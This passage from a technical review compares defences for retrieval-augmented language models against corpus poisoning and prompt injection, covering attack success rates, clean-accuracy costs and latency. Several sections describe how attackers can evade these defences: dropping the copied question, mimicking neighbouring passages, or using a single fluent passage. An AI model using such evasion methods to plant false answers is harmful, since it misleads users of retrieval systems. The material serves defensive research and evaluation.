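Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that GRADA weakens as the number of poisoned passages grows. They report that when half of the retrieved passages were poisoned, HRSIM still lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 27% and filtered out 38% of the poisoned passages. If nearly every attack succeeded without the defence, as happened when they retrieved only poisoned text, about 73% would still succeed with it. This holds whether the 27% is a relative reduction or a difference in percentage points.

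The second figure is worse than it looks, because choosing five passages at random from a pool of ten would filter out half of the poisoned ones on average. The derivation above predicts a result close to chance, since a poisoned group and a benign group have the same average score. HRSIM may fall slightly below chance because some benign passages have no links, while poisoned passages that share a copied question nearly always have some.

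Results from Yin and colleagues, who proposed the competing method ProGRank, at first seem to contradict this. They also planted five PoisonedRAG passages per question, and GRADA cut the ASR from 94% to 8% on HotpotQA, from 61% to 3% on Natural Questions and from 89% to 10% on MS MARCO.

The size of the pool probably explains much of the difference. Yin and colleagues had 50 clean passages for each question, so the poisoned ones made up about a tenth of the pool instead of half. A closed group of five would still average 1/M, but that is far too low to reach the top five of 55 passages, because the most central benign passages will usually score well above it. GRADA's advice to retrieve at least twice as many passages as the system keeps may therefore be too low when the attacker plants several. Another possible reason is that Yin and colleagues used the HotFlip version of PoisonedRAG, which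 GRADA had found easier to remove when there was only one poisoned passage.

In the same test, ProGRank had a lower ASR than GRADA on all three datasets, but it did not always lead on how often the system gave the correct answer and not the attacker's. On Natural Questions, averaged over three attacks, that rate was 57% with GRADA and 38% with ProGRank. On HotpotQA it was 29% with GRADA and 39% with ProGRank, and on MS MARCO the two were about level.

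### Resembling the neighbours as well as the query

An attacker who can plant only one passage has to make it more like the benign ones. In the four-passage example, p would need a similarity of about 0.8 to each of a, b and c before it displaced one of them under HRSIM. That may be hard, since the benign passages' similarities to one another are only 0.60 to 0.70. But p doesn't need a near-perfect match to the query once it is in the pool, and lowering its query similarity from 0.95 to 0.70 would reduce the similarity it needs to its neighbours to about 0.7.

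The simplest way for an attacker to adapt is to leave the copied question out of the poisoned text. In Zou and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, including the question hardly affected retrieval, so text without it would be retrieved almost as often and would avoid much of HRSIM's penalty. Zheng and colleagues' main experiments don't test this attack, although doing so would be one of the most informative tests.

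*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) promotes a document that the retriever would normally rank far down the list, such as an advertisement. The attack optimises for closeness to the query (weight 0.6) and to a benign passage that represents one of the topics in the search results (weight 0.4). The attacker can't inspect the retriever but can send it queries and see the top ten results.

On MS MARCO documents, the altered text reached the top ten for 55.4% of the targets that started between 101st and 200th place, and for 34.9% of those that started below 1,000th. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 43.5% and 24.4%. When Wei and colleagues kept the optimised wording but did not start from the representative passages, the figures fell to 47.2% and 15.6%. Resemblance to benign text therefore helps most when the target starts far from the query.

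Wei and colleagues then passed the successful documents through a neural reranker, which pushed most of them down again. In lists of 100, their average position was between 64th and 90th, depending on their starting position. Wei and colleagues didn't test a defence based on consistency, and they leave defences to future work.

The claim that such text could defeat GRADA is therefore an inference, and it may not hold. The objective pulls the text towards one topic centre, while GRADA adds up a passage's similarity to the whole pool. SentAttack measures only whether a document ranks high, and adding a false answer to the text might make it less similar to the benign passages. Still, the attack shows that someone with ordinary query access can find out what the neighbouring passages look like, and GRADA works best when the attacker doesn't know this.

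### Tests with an informed attacker

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) contains the clearest adaptive test from that year, run against the paper's own defence. The paper evaluates this three-layer defence on the full Natural Questions collection with the poisoned passages that Zou and colleagues released. Over 100 target questions, the ASR fell from 79% to 1%. The paper reports that the protection did not hold once the attacker could adapt to it.

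Its findings on how much poisoning the defence tolerates also bear on the methods that count answers. *TriShieldRAG* had derived that the defence should hold if fewer than half of the passages were poisoned. The measured boundary was 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO. The two low values are probably due to poisoned passages always answering the question, while many benign ones are merely on the same topic, so the attacker can supply most of the answers with a minority of the passages. Agreement within the system's panel was highest where the attack succeeded 99% of the time, so an operator who took unanimity as a sign of safety would have been most confident in the worst cases.

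An attack can also exploit a defence's weakness without being tuned against it. CRCP, which Nie and colleagues designed to survive chunking and reranking, needs only one fluent passage. It largely defeated four defences, including TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG. Nie and colleagues say this is because a single passage forms no cluster and its embedding overlaps with those of ordinary text.

This explains why clustering failed but not why TrustRAG's second stage did, since checking passages against the model's own knowledge had stopped most single PoisonedRAG passages. CRCP's more polished text may be better at overriding that knowledge. *DenialRAG* (2026) targets this weakness with an attack that, as its subtitle indicates, uses a single document containing a denial of the model's own knowledge. Its evaluation covers TrustRAG and RobustRAG. *Divide and Doubt* (2026) takes the other route in the table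 above, spreading an attack over several diverse passages.

Some designers have tested their own defences this way more than others. Zhou and colleagues tried reworded passages against TrustRAG, and Shen and colleagues tried an injection against ReliabilityRAG that offered both answers at once. Both attacks target the signal that the defence uses, though neither team searched fully for the best attack. *BiRD* reports no attack designed to evade it, and Zheng and colleagues' main experiments include none designed to evade GRADA. Yin and colleagues ran their evasive attacks only against ProGRank, so their comparison doesn't show how well GRADA withstands attacks designed to evade it.

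### Thirteen attacks and seven defences

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues proposes no defence of its own, which is an advantage. It uses 100 target questions for each type of attack. GPT-4o-mini answers them from the five passages with the highest cosine similarity and also judges the responses, which avoids the errors of string matching. The benchmark tests seven defences, including TrustRAG and RobustRAG but not GRADA, BiRD or ReliabilityRAG.

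The table shows part of the results for Natural Questions, with ASR first and accuracy second. CorruptRAG-AK is one of two versions of the CorruptRAG attack.

| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | RobustRAG | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 62% / 27% | 60% / 27% | 31% / 43% | 5% / 68% |
| Prompt injection (black-box) | 94% / 2% | 94% / 3% | 28% / 39% | 3% / 72% |
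| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% / 4% | 89% / 4% | 26% / 46% | 4% / 70% |

TrustRAG held the ASR to 6% or less against all thirteen attacks, which is good independent evidence that it works against attacks not designed to evade it. However, PoisonedRAG's passages filled more than nine-tenths of the context, and a group of similar passages is what TrustRAG's clustering is designed to detect. Zhang and colleagues still conclude that TrustRAG's ability to counter poisoning remains limited. The better support for that conclusion is its accuracy, which stayed near 70% against the attacks that aimed at a particular wrong answer.

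RobustRAG did better than its theory would predict. It halved PoisonedRAG's success rate even though nearly all the passages in the context were poisoned, and its guarantee holds only when few are. The correct answers can hardly have come from a benign majority, so some presumably came from the language model's own knowledge.

Results for attacks that try to make the system refuse need to be interpreted differently, because a defence may cause refusals itself. Phantom's passages never reached the context in this benchmark, and the undefended system refused none of the questions. With RobustRAG, the system refused 14% of them, and the benchmark counts those refusals as successful attacks. Dahal and Xiong note that such benchmarks report only overall rates, which can hide how a defence changes the answer to each question.

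Zhang and colleagues also enlarged the question sets with passages that contain the correct answer. In the original Natural Questions collection, most target questions retrieve only one such passage. Adding a moderate number cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against the undefended system from 62% to 11%, and adding a larger number cut it to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK's success rate fell more slowly, from 88% to 50% and then 20%.

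The number of correct passages that answer a question affects how hard it is for an attacker to supply most of the pool. Five poisoned passages are enough when they compete with one correct passage, but not when they compete with dozens. This is consistent with Zou and colleagues' finding that a larger collection alone gave almost no protection, since the additional passages protect a question only if they answer it. An operator can rarely add correct answers on demand, but a collection with several passages on each important subject is harder to poison.

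### Defences tested by their competitors

Other groups have rerun RobustRAG more often than any other method, and their results vary widely. The table gives the results for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, first without a defence and then with RobustRAG. The accuracy columns are not strictly comparable, because Zheng and colleagues require an exact match, Zhang and colleagues use a model as judge, and *BiRD* searches the output for the answer string.

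| Tested by | Language model | Poisoned passages | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One | 56% → 2% | 33% → 54% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Llama3.1-8b | One | 49% → 3% | 33% → 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Nearly all of five | 62% → 31% | 27% → 43% |
| *BiRD* | Qwen2.5-7B | Five among 20 | 89% → 62% | 34% → 42% |
| *BiRD* | Llama-3.1-8B | Five among 20 | 85% → 45% | 76% → 33% |
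| *BiRD* | Mistral-7B | Five among 20 | 91% → 49% | 20% → 18% |

With one poisoned passage, RobustRAG is about as secure as GRADA, even in the tests that introduced GRADA. Zheng and colleagues say HRSIM outperforms every other approach, but in their own tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, RobustRAG did better on HotpotQA. Under PoisonedRAG, the ASR was 11% for RobustRAG and 10% for HRSIM, but RobustRAG answered 62.5% of the questions correctly and HRSIM 51%. Under prompt injection, RobustRAG reduced the ASR to zero, while HRSIM left it at 27%. RobustRAG's results are surprising because it reads one passage at a time, and HotpotQA's questions are supposed to need two. HRSIM was more accurate on the other two datasets with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and on all three with Llama3.1-8b.

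The two groups got opposite results for prompt injection on Natural Questions. RobustRAG lowered the ASR from 98% to zero in Zheng and colleagues' test, but raised it from 26% to 79% in *BiRD*'s test with Qwen2.5-7B and the Contriever retriever.

RobustRAG's threshold for keeping a keyword may explain the result. With the settings that Xiang and colleagues chose for short answers, RobustRAG keeps a keyword once three passages support it, however many passages there are, so five poisoned passages can meet the threshold but one can't. In the undefended system, 15 benign passages also share the context with the injected instructions and may weaken their effect. RobustRAG loses this benefit because it answers from each passage separately, and many of the benign passages contribute no answer to compete with the injected one. If *BiRD* kept the original settings, it tested RobustRAG under conditions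 the defence wasn't designed for.

The same applies to ReliabilityRAG, whose main theorem assumes that at most a fifth of the passages are poisoned, or four out of 20. With five poisoned passages and Qwen2.5-7B as the language model, *BiRD* measured an ASR of 70% against ReliabilityRAG on Natural Questions. Five passages that repeat one wrong answer could easily match or outnumber the benign passages that contain the right one.

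None of this explains why both methods did so poorly when there was no attack. With Mistral-7B and Contriever on Natural Questions, the system answered 76% of the questions correctly without a defence, 17% with RobustRAG and 9% with ReliabilityRAG. On HotpotQA, the corresponding figures were 79%, 2% and 4%. Shen and colleagues, who designed ReliabilityRAG, had measured 55% to 58% accuracy on Natural Questions with a Mistral-7B model under a prompt injection attack.

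Their passages came from Google and they scored the answers differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The passages in *BiRD* seem to have been good enough, since the undefended system reached 76%. A mismatch between Mistral-7B and the prompts is more plausible, particularly as InstructRAG, a defence that changes the prompt in another way, also reached only 25% on Natural Questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, the losses were much smaller, and accuracy without an attack was 62% for RobustRAG and 54% for ReliabilityRAG.

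The ASR is also meaningless when accuracy is very low, because a system that rarely gives a usable answer will rarely give the attacker's answer. On MS MARCO with Mistral-7B, ReliabilityRAG held the ASR for prompt injection to 3%, the lowest in the comparison, but only 6% of its answers were correct.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B therefore give a fairer comparison of the three defences. BiRD is still well ahead on that model, with an ASR of 16% on Natural Questions, compared with 62% for RobustRAG and 70% for ReliabilityRAG. But *BiRD* chose its threshold from the scores of PoisonedRAG passages, while the other two defences faced more poison than they were designed to handle. A test with one or two poisoned passages among 20 might well narrow the gap.

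## What robust ranking costs on ordinary queries

A ranking defence runs on every query, but an attacker targets only some of them. On the others, the defence may improve the context by removing off-topic passages, or worsen it by removing a passage needed to answer the query.

HRSIM, the version of GRADA with a query penalty, would lower the score of a help page headed "How do I reset my password?" when a user asks exactly that question. HRSIM and plain similarity can also drop a useful passage because nothing else in the pool resembles it, which should do the most harm on questions that need dissimilar passages. TrustRAG and BiRD may remove true passages that resemble one another, so they should do the most harm in collections with a lot of repeated content.

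### GRADA without an attack

Zheng and colleagues ran their question sets without any poisoned passages. Each cell gives the exact match (EM) percentage, first without a defence and then with HRSIM.

| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.3 → 50.0 | 58.6 → 62.0 | 76.0 → 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7 → 51.0 | 58.7 → 62.0 | 65.0 → 65.0 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 56.7 → 43.3 | 50.0 → 54.7 | 55.0 → 57.0 |
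| Llama3.1-70b | 60.0 → 32.0 | 66.7 → 54.7 | 53.7 → 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 46.0 → 30.0 | 50.7 → 44.7 | 51.0 → 48.7 |

HRSIM lowers scores only slightly on MS MARCO, but every model loses between 10 and 28 points on HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, three models gain a few points and two lose 6 and 12. The ranking doesn't depend on the language model, so all five should have received the same passages, and the differences between models must come from how they used those passages. Some models may have replied "I don't know" more often, as the prompt allowed, or worded a correct answer in a way that EM counts as wrong. Each set has 100 questions, so a gain of three points is only three more correct answers.

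Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRADA can defend a system without compromising its overall EM, although they call the HotpotQA loss significant. For Llama3.1-70b, that loss cancels most of the benefit of retrieval. Retrieved passages raised the model's HotpotQA score from 26% to 60%, and HRSIM removed 28 of those 34 points.

Comparing HRSIM with an undefended system also makes it look slightly better than it should, because an operator could use the same reranking step to improve relevance. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, BGE-reranker raised EM to 68.0% on HotpotQA, 64.7% on Natural Questions and 78.3% on MS MARCO. HRSIM's EM was 18 points lower on HotpotQA and about three points lower on each of the others.

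### Two passages with little in common

The query penalty causes only part of the HotpotQA loss. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 64.0% with embedding similarity alone, 57.3% with BM25 similarity alone and 50.0% with HRSIM. HRSIM also uses BM25, so the penalty accounts for the last drop of about seven points. Across all five models, the penalty lowered scores by between four and eight points. For Llama3.1-70b, switching from embeddings to BM25 lowered the score by 21 points, and the penalty lowered it by another seven.

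The earlier question about Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue shows why. The passage on 888 7th Avenue describes an office skyscraper and gives its height in feet and metres, completion date, and number of floors. The passage on 750 Seventh Avenue, an irrelevant building, does the same in nearly the same words. The passage on Random House Tower describes a 52-storey mixed-use tower, also known as the Park Imperial Apartments, and shares little of this wording.

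Suppose the pool contains these three passages and a fourth about 1540 Broadway, another irrelevant building. The similarities below are invented, and the scores follow from GRADA's formulas with the usual settings.

| Pair | Similarity | HRSIM weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random House Tower and 888 7th Avenue | 0.45 | 0 |
| Random House Tower and 1540 Broadway | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Random House Tower and 750 Seventh Avenue | 0.40 | 0 |
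| 888 7th Avenue and 1540 Broadway | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 888 7th Avenue and 750 Seventh Avenue | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 1540 Broadway and 750 Seventh Avenue | 0.60 | 0.24 |

| Passage | Query similarity | Score with plain similarity | Score with HRSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random House Tower | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 888 7th Avenue | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 1540 Broadway | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 750 Seventh Avenue | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

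The two most relevant passages contain everything the system needs. If it kept only two passages, plain similarity would replace the one on Random House Tower with the one on 750 Seventh Avenue. HRSIM would keep only the two irrelevant passages, because it subtracts 0.56 from the link between the two good matches and only 0.36 from the link between the two poor ones. Even if the system kept three passages, both methods would drop the one on Random House Tower.

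Methods that answer from one passage at a time can also fail here, because neither of the two passages needed mentions both buildings. ReliabilityRAG would drop both if each led to the answer "I don't know". RobustRAG's keyword aggregation can still do well on multi-hop questions, but its success depends heavily on the model. On HotpotQA, it scored 68.3% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, four points above the undefended system, but only 24.3% with Llama3.1-70b, compared with 60.0% for the undefended system.

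### Removing passages that resemble one another

In *BiRD*'s experiments, the method lowers clean accuracy for almost every combination of retriever and language model. With Qwen2.5-7B and the ANCE retriever, accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.61 on Natural Questions, from 0.81 to 0.59 on MS MARCO and from 0.61 to 0.49 on HotpotQA. The average loss across all nine combinations was about 13 points on each of Natural Questions and MS MARCO, and 8 on HotpotQA. GRADA lost the most accuracy on HotpotQA, so the two methods do worst on different question sets, as one would expect because they treat similar passages in opposite ways.

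Strangely, BiRD was more accurate under PoisonedRAG than without an attack in 20 of the 27 combinations. In the Natural Questions example above, its accuracy was 0.75 under attack and 0.61 without. *BiRD* doesn't explain this, but the scoring rule suggests a reason. BiRD removes a passage if searching with it returns results in the same order as searching with the query. In a clean pool, the passages it removes may well be those closest to the subject of the question. When poisoned passages take the top places, the order changes, and a good benign passage is less likely to reproduce it. The filter then removes the poison and keeps passages that it would have removed on an ordinary query.

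An operator can reduce the loss of clean accuracy by raising BiRD's threshold. At a threshold of 1, BiRD removes a passage with a relevance of 0.9 if its rank correlation is above 0.10. That cutoff rises to 0.55 at a threshold of 2 and 0.70 at 3. Thresholds between 2 and 3 do best on the published curve, which plots accuracy alongside the attack success rate (ASR), apparently from the same attacked runs. If so, the curve is little help in estimating how much each threshold reduces clean accuracy.

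TrustRAG appears to lose less accuracy. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Mistral-Nemo-12B, the clustering stage alone lowered clean accuracy from 78% to 74% on HotpotQA, from 69% to 66% on Natural Questions and from 82% to 79% on MS MARCO. Adding the second stage, which consults the model's memory, returned all three figures to their original values. The losses from clustering alone are small given that it can discard up to a third of clean passages, so many of the discarded passages were probably redundant or irrelevant.

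The Natural Questions result is only weak evidence that the lost passages didn't matter, because Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 70% on that set without retrieval. HotpotQA is a better test because the model scored only 57% without retrieval. Si and colleagues' concern that clustering discards useful text therefore seems justified for the first stage alone, but the second stage can compensate when the model already knows the answer.

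### Checking answers without an attack

When no passages are poisoned, ReliabilityRAG scores highest of the methods that compare answers, at least in its designers' own tests. The table gives Shen and colleagues' results with ten passages per query, first the percentage accuracy on Natural Questions and then the average score out of 100 for short biographies.

| Language model | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
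|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56.2 / 72.9 | 46.4 / 58.6 | 60.0 / 73.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.4 / 72.6 | 51.4 / 56.0 | 60.2 / 73.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.6 / 81.0 | 60.4 / 61.2 | 66.0 / 80.1 |

RobustRAG loses the most performance on biographies, as expected given its reliance on keywords. ReliabilityRAG's small gains on Natural Questions may come mainly from dropping passages that produce "I don't know", since only about three in ten of the retrieved passages contained the answer. The test doesn't separate the effect of this filter from that of the contradiction check.

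*BiRD* measured much lower clean accuracy for both methods, as the previous section discussed, so it is hard to say how well these results carry over to other prompts and collections. Zheng and colleagues' tests of RobustRAG include another doubtful figure. Using keyword aggregation on MS MARCO, Llama3.1-70b scored 15.3% with no attack but 58.0% under PoisonedRAG. The 15.3% may be a copying error, because it matches the score for answering from memory, down to the reported variation.

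### How many attacks would justify the loss

Whether HRSIM improves average accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Let L be the EM that it loses on clean queries and G the EM that it gains on attacked ones. If attackers target a share p of all queries, HRSIM raises average EM when pG exceeds (1 − p)L, that is, when

p > L / (L + G)

With GPT-3.5-Turbo on HotpotQA, HRSIM lowers EM from 64.3% to 50.0% without attacks, a loss of 14.3 points, and raises it from 32.3% to 51.0% under PoisonedRAG, a gain of 18.7 points. It therefore breaks even when attackers target 14.3/(14.3 + 18.7), or about 43%, of queries. On MS MARCO, it loses only 0.7 points without attacks and gains 30.5 points under attack (from 41.0% to 71.5%), so it breaks even at about 2%. On Natural Questions, it raises EM even without attacks. The same calculation for the other models gives the following break-even rates.

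| Language model | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 43% | Gains at any rate | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | Gains at any rate | Gains at any rate above zero |
| Llama3.1-8b | 66% | Gains at any rate | Gains at any rate |
| Llama3.1-70b | 99% | 34% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7b | 62% | 30% | 18% |

These break-even rates are rough, because a change of two or three questions in a hundred can shift some of them substantially. They also depend on the attack. PIA, the prompt injection attack, reduced GPT-3.5-Turbo's EM on HotpotQA to zero, and HRSIM raised it to 41.7%, which lowers the break-even rate to 26%. BiRD's break-even rate for Qwen2.5-7B with ANCE on Natural Questions is about 28% under PoisonedRAG, with five poisoned passages per question.

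Attackers are unlikely to target anywhere near 43% of a real system's queries. The rate counts queries rather than distinct questions, so a few planted passages could have a large effect if they target a very popular question. Still, judged by average EM alone, HRSIM would make little sense for a service that mostly answers multi-hop questions.

Average EM treats a planted falsehood as no worse than an ordinary error. That is a poor assumption when an attacker chooses the answer, since a harmful link or a dangerous medical claim can do far more damage than a wrong date or "I don't know". Suppose one successful attack does as much harm as v ordinary errors, and let D be the number of points by which HRSIM lowers the ASR. The break-even rate becomes

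p = L / (L + G + (v − 1)D)

For GPT-3.5-Turbo on HotpotQA, D is 49. The break-even rate falls from 43% to 17% if a planted answer is twice as harmful as an ordinary error, and to 3% if it is ten times as harmful. For an operator who expects attacks on 1% of queries, HRSIM is worthwhile on this set only if they consider a successful attack at least about 30 times as bad as an ordinary error. On MS MARCO, where HRSIM barely reduces accuracy on ordinary queries, the decision hardly depends on v.

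### A correct update among nine outdated passages

When facts change, the newest passage can be the only correct one, and a consistency check may treat it like an attack. Clean accuracy on these question sets may not reflect such errors.

Suppose a company appointed a new chief executive last week. A search for "Who runs the company?" retrieves ten passages, of which one names her and nine name her predecessor. Every passage has a similarity of 0.70 to the query. The nine old passages have a similarity of 0.80 to one another and 0.60 to the one that names her.

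With plain similarity, each old passage has a total link weight of 8 × 0.80 + 0.60 = 7.0, and the update has 9 × 0.60 = 5.4. HRSIM subtracts 0.56 from every link, which leaves totals of 1.96 and 0.36. GRADA ranks the update last with either weighting, so a system that keeps five passages drops it and gives the model five old passages that all name the wrong person.

RobustRAG would also discard the new name, because it keeps a keyword only if at least two of the ten answers contain it, and just one does. ReliabilityRAG would keep the nine compatible passages and discard the one that contradicts them all. Ranking the update first wouldn't help, because ReliabilityRAG uses rank only to choose between sets of equal size.

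TrustRAG might do better by accident, because its clustering stage could remove the nine old passages if they were near-copies and leave the update. But its second stage compares the remaining text with what the model learned in training, which would still point to the predecessor if training ended before last week.

Giving newer or more reliable passages extra weight might help. Shen and colleagues suggest a variant of ReliabilityRAG that selects the compatible set with the greatest total weight rather than the one with the most passages. The update would then be selected if it outweighed the other nine passages combined. If weights fall by 10% at each rank, as in their sampling method, an update ranked first weighs 1 and the others total about 5.5, so it still isn't selected. For it to be selected, each passage would have to weigh no more than about half as much as the one ranked above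 it.

Such steep weights would also let a single poisoned passage in first place override nine correct ones. Any guarantee that one passage cannot change the answer has the same problem, because it also stops a correct passage from changing it. A system can treat true and false passages differently only if it has evidence that an attacker can't easily supply, such as a date the operator recorded or a source only trusted staff can edit. Even a genuine date doesn't prove that a passage is true, since an attacker's passage is often new as well.

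On disputed questions, ReliabilityRAG can also lead the model to present a live dispute as settled. If six passages support one view and four support another, it passes only the six to the model. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that some questions have several valid answers and say their method would favour the view in the highest-ranked passages, but their algorithm keeps the larger group regardless of rank. They suggest that a future system could detect several highly ranked groups and summarise each view or ask the user to clarify. This might work for a split of six to four, but a single passage with newer information would be hard to distinguish from a single poisoned one.

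RealtimeQA, the set of news questions, is the closest these experiments come to testing changing facts. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on it from 64% to 70% and barely changed GPT-4o-mini's, which went from 77% to 76%. Shen and colleagues reused 100 older questions with saved search results, partly because current results might no longer match the reference answers. The test wasn't designed to put one recent report against many outdated ones, so its good results are weak evidence about that case.

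### What takes the time

GRADA is fast because it makes no calls to a language model. Zheng and colleagues measured the average time per query with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Method | Defence alone | Whole query |
|---|---|---|
| GRADA, plain similarity by BM25 | 0.02 s | 0.97 s |
| GRADA, HRSIM | 0.05 s | 1.05 s |
| GRADA, plain similarity by embeddings | 0.62 s | 1.56 s |
| RobustRAG, keyword aggregation | 11.59 s | 12.61 s |

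GRADA spends most of its computation comparing passages in pairs. A pool of ten passages has 45 pairs, and BM25 must score each pair twice because the score depends on which passage is treated as the query. The embedding version was probably slower because it encoded the passages again, and reusing the retriever's stored vectors could avoid most of that time. A run of the experiment on GPT-3.5-Turbo cost $0.50 with or without GRADA.

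In keyword aggregation, the language model answers from each passage separately. Producing the final answer takes about one second in every row of the table, so 11.59 seconds is roughly the time needed to run ten or so such calls one after another. The calls don't depend on one another, so running them together can greatly reduce the wait. Shen and colleagues did this for ReliabilityRAG on a single A100 graphics processor. With Mistral-7B and ten passages, the median time per query was 0.61 seconds, compared with 0.17 for the undefended system. The separate answers took 0.27 seconds, the contradiction checks 0.03, and the search for the largest compatible set less than 0.001.

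*BiRD* reports 11 to 17 seconds for ReliabilityRAG with a Mistral-7B model, about 20 times as long. A difference this large probably reflects the implementation more than the method, so comparisons of waiting time between papers mean little. Running the calls at the same time doesn't reduce computation. But each call reads only one passage, so ten calls read about as much passage text as one ordinary prompt containing all ten. ReliabilityRAG then reads the selected passages again for the final answer, so it should need roughly twice as much computation as an undefended system, plus what the repeated instructions and extra answers require.

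BiRD reportedly adds about 0.9 seconds per query on average, but its designers' published timings don't include the undefended system. Most of the extra work is searching the collection again with each of the 20 retrieved passages. The software can run these searches together, so they need not take 20 times as long as a single search.

*BiRD* also suggests computing the similarity of every pair of passages in advance. For the 2,681,468 passages of Natural Questions, the full table would have about 7.2 trillion entries and take up 29 terabytes at four bytes per entry. But BiRD needs only each passage's 20 nearest neighbours, and those lists would have about 54 million entries in total and fit in roughly 215 megabytes. The operator would have to update the lists whenever the collection changed, since a newly planted passage would otherwise be missing from its neighbours' results.

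### The cost of a larger pool

A larger candidate pool gives GRADA more benign passages to replace a poisoned one, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the pool size. Fifty passages form 1,225 pairs, about 27 times as many as ten passages do. If HRSIM's entire 0.05-second runtime grew at that rate, fifty passages would take about 1.4 seconds. The number of searches BiRD runs grows only in proportion to the number of passages.

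ReliabilityRAG's exact method has a stricter limit on pool size because it checks every subset of the pool, of which there are 1,024 for ten passages, about a million for 20 and about 10¹⁵ for 50. Shen and colleagues' sampling method avoids this growth by always comparing 20 answers. With 50 passages and Mistral-7B, the sampling method took 1.32 seconds per query, compared with 0.25 seconds for the undefended system.

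The larger pool improved clean accuracy slightly but weakened protection against a poisoned passage at the top. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, clean accuracy was 70% with ten passages and the exact method, and 72% with 50 passages and sampling. When a prompt injection was ranked first, accuracy was 68% with the first setup and 54% with the second. Because the method changed along with the pool size, the drop may come from sampling rather than the extra passages.

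Drawing more samples doesn't solve this, and each sample requires another call to the model. In Shen and colleagues' tests, more samples generally improved accuracy when the poisoned passage was in the middle or at the bottom of the list, but made little difference when it was first. A poisoned passage with a large share of the weight keeps appearing in new samples, so drawing more of them adds few clean answers.
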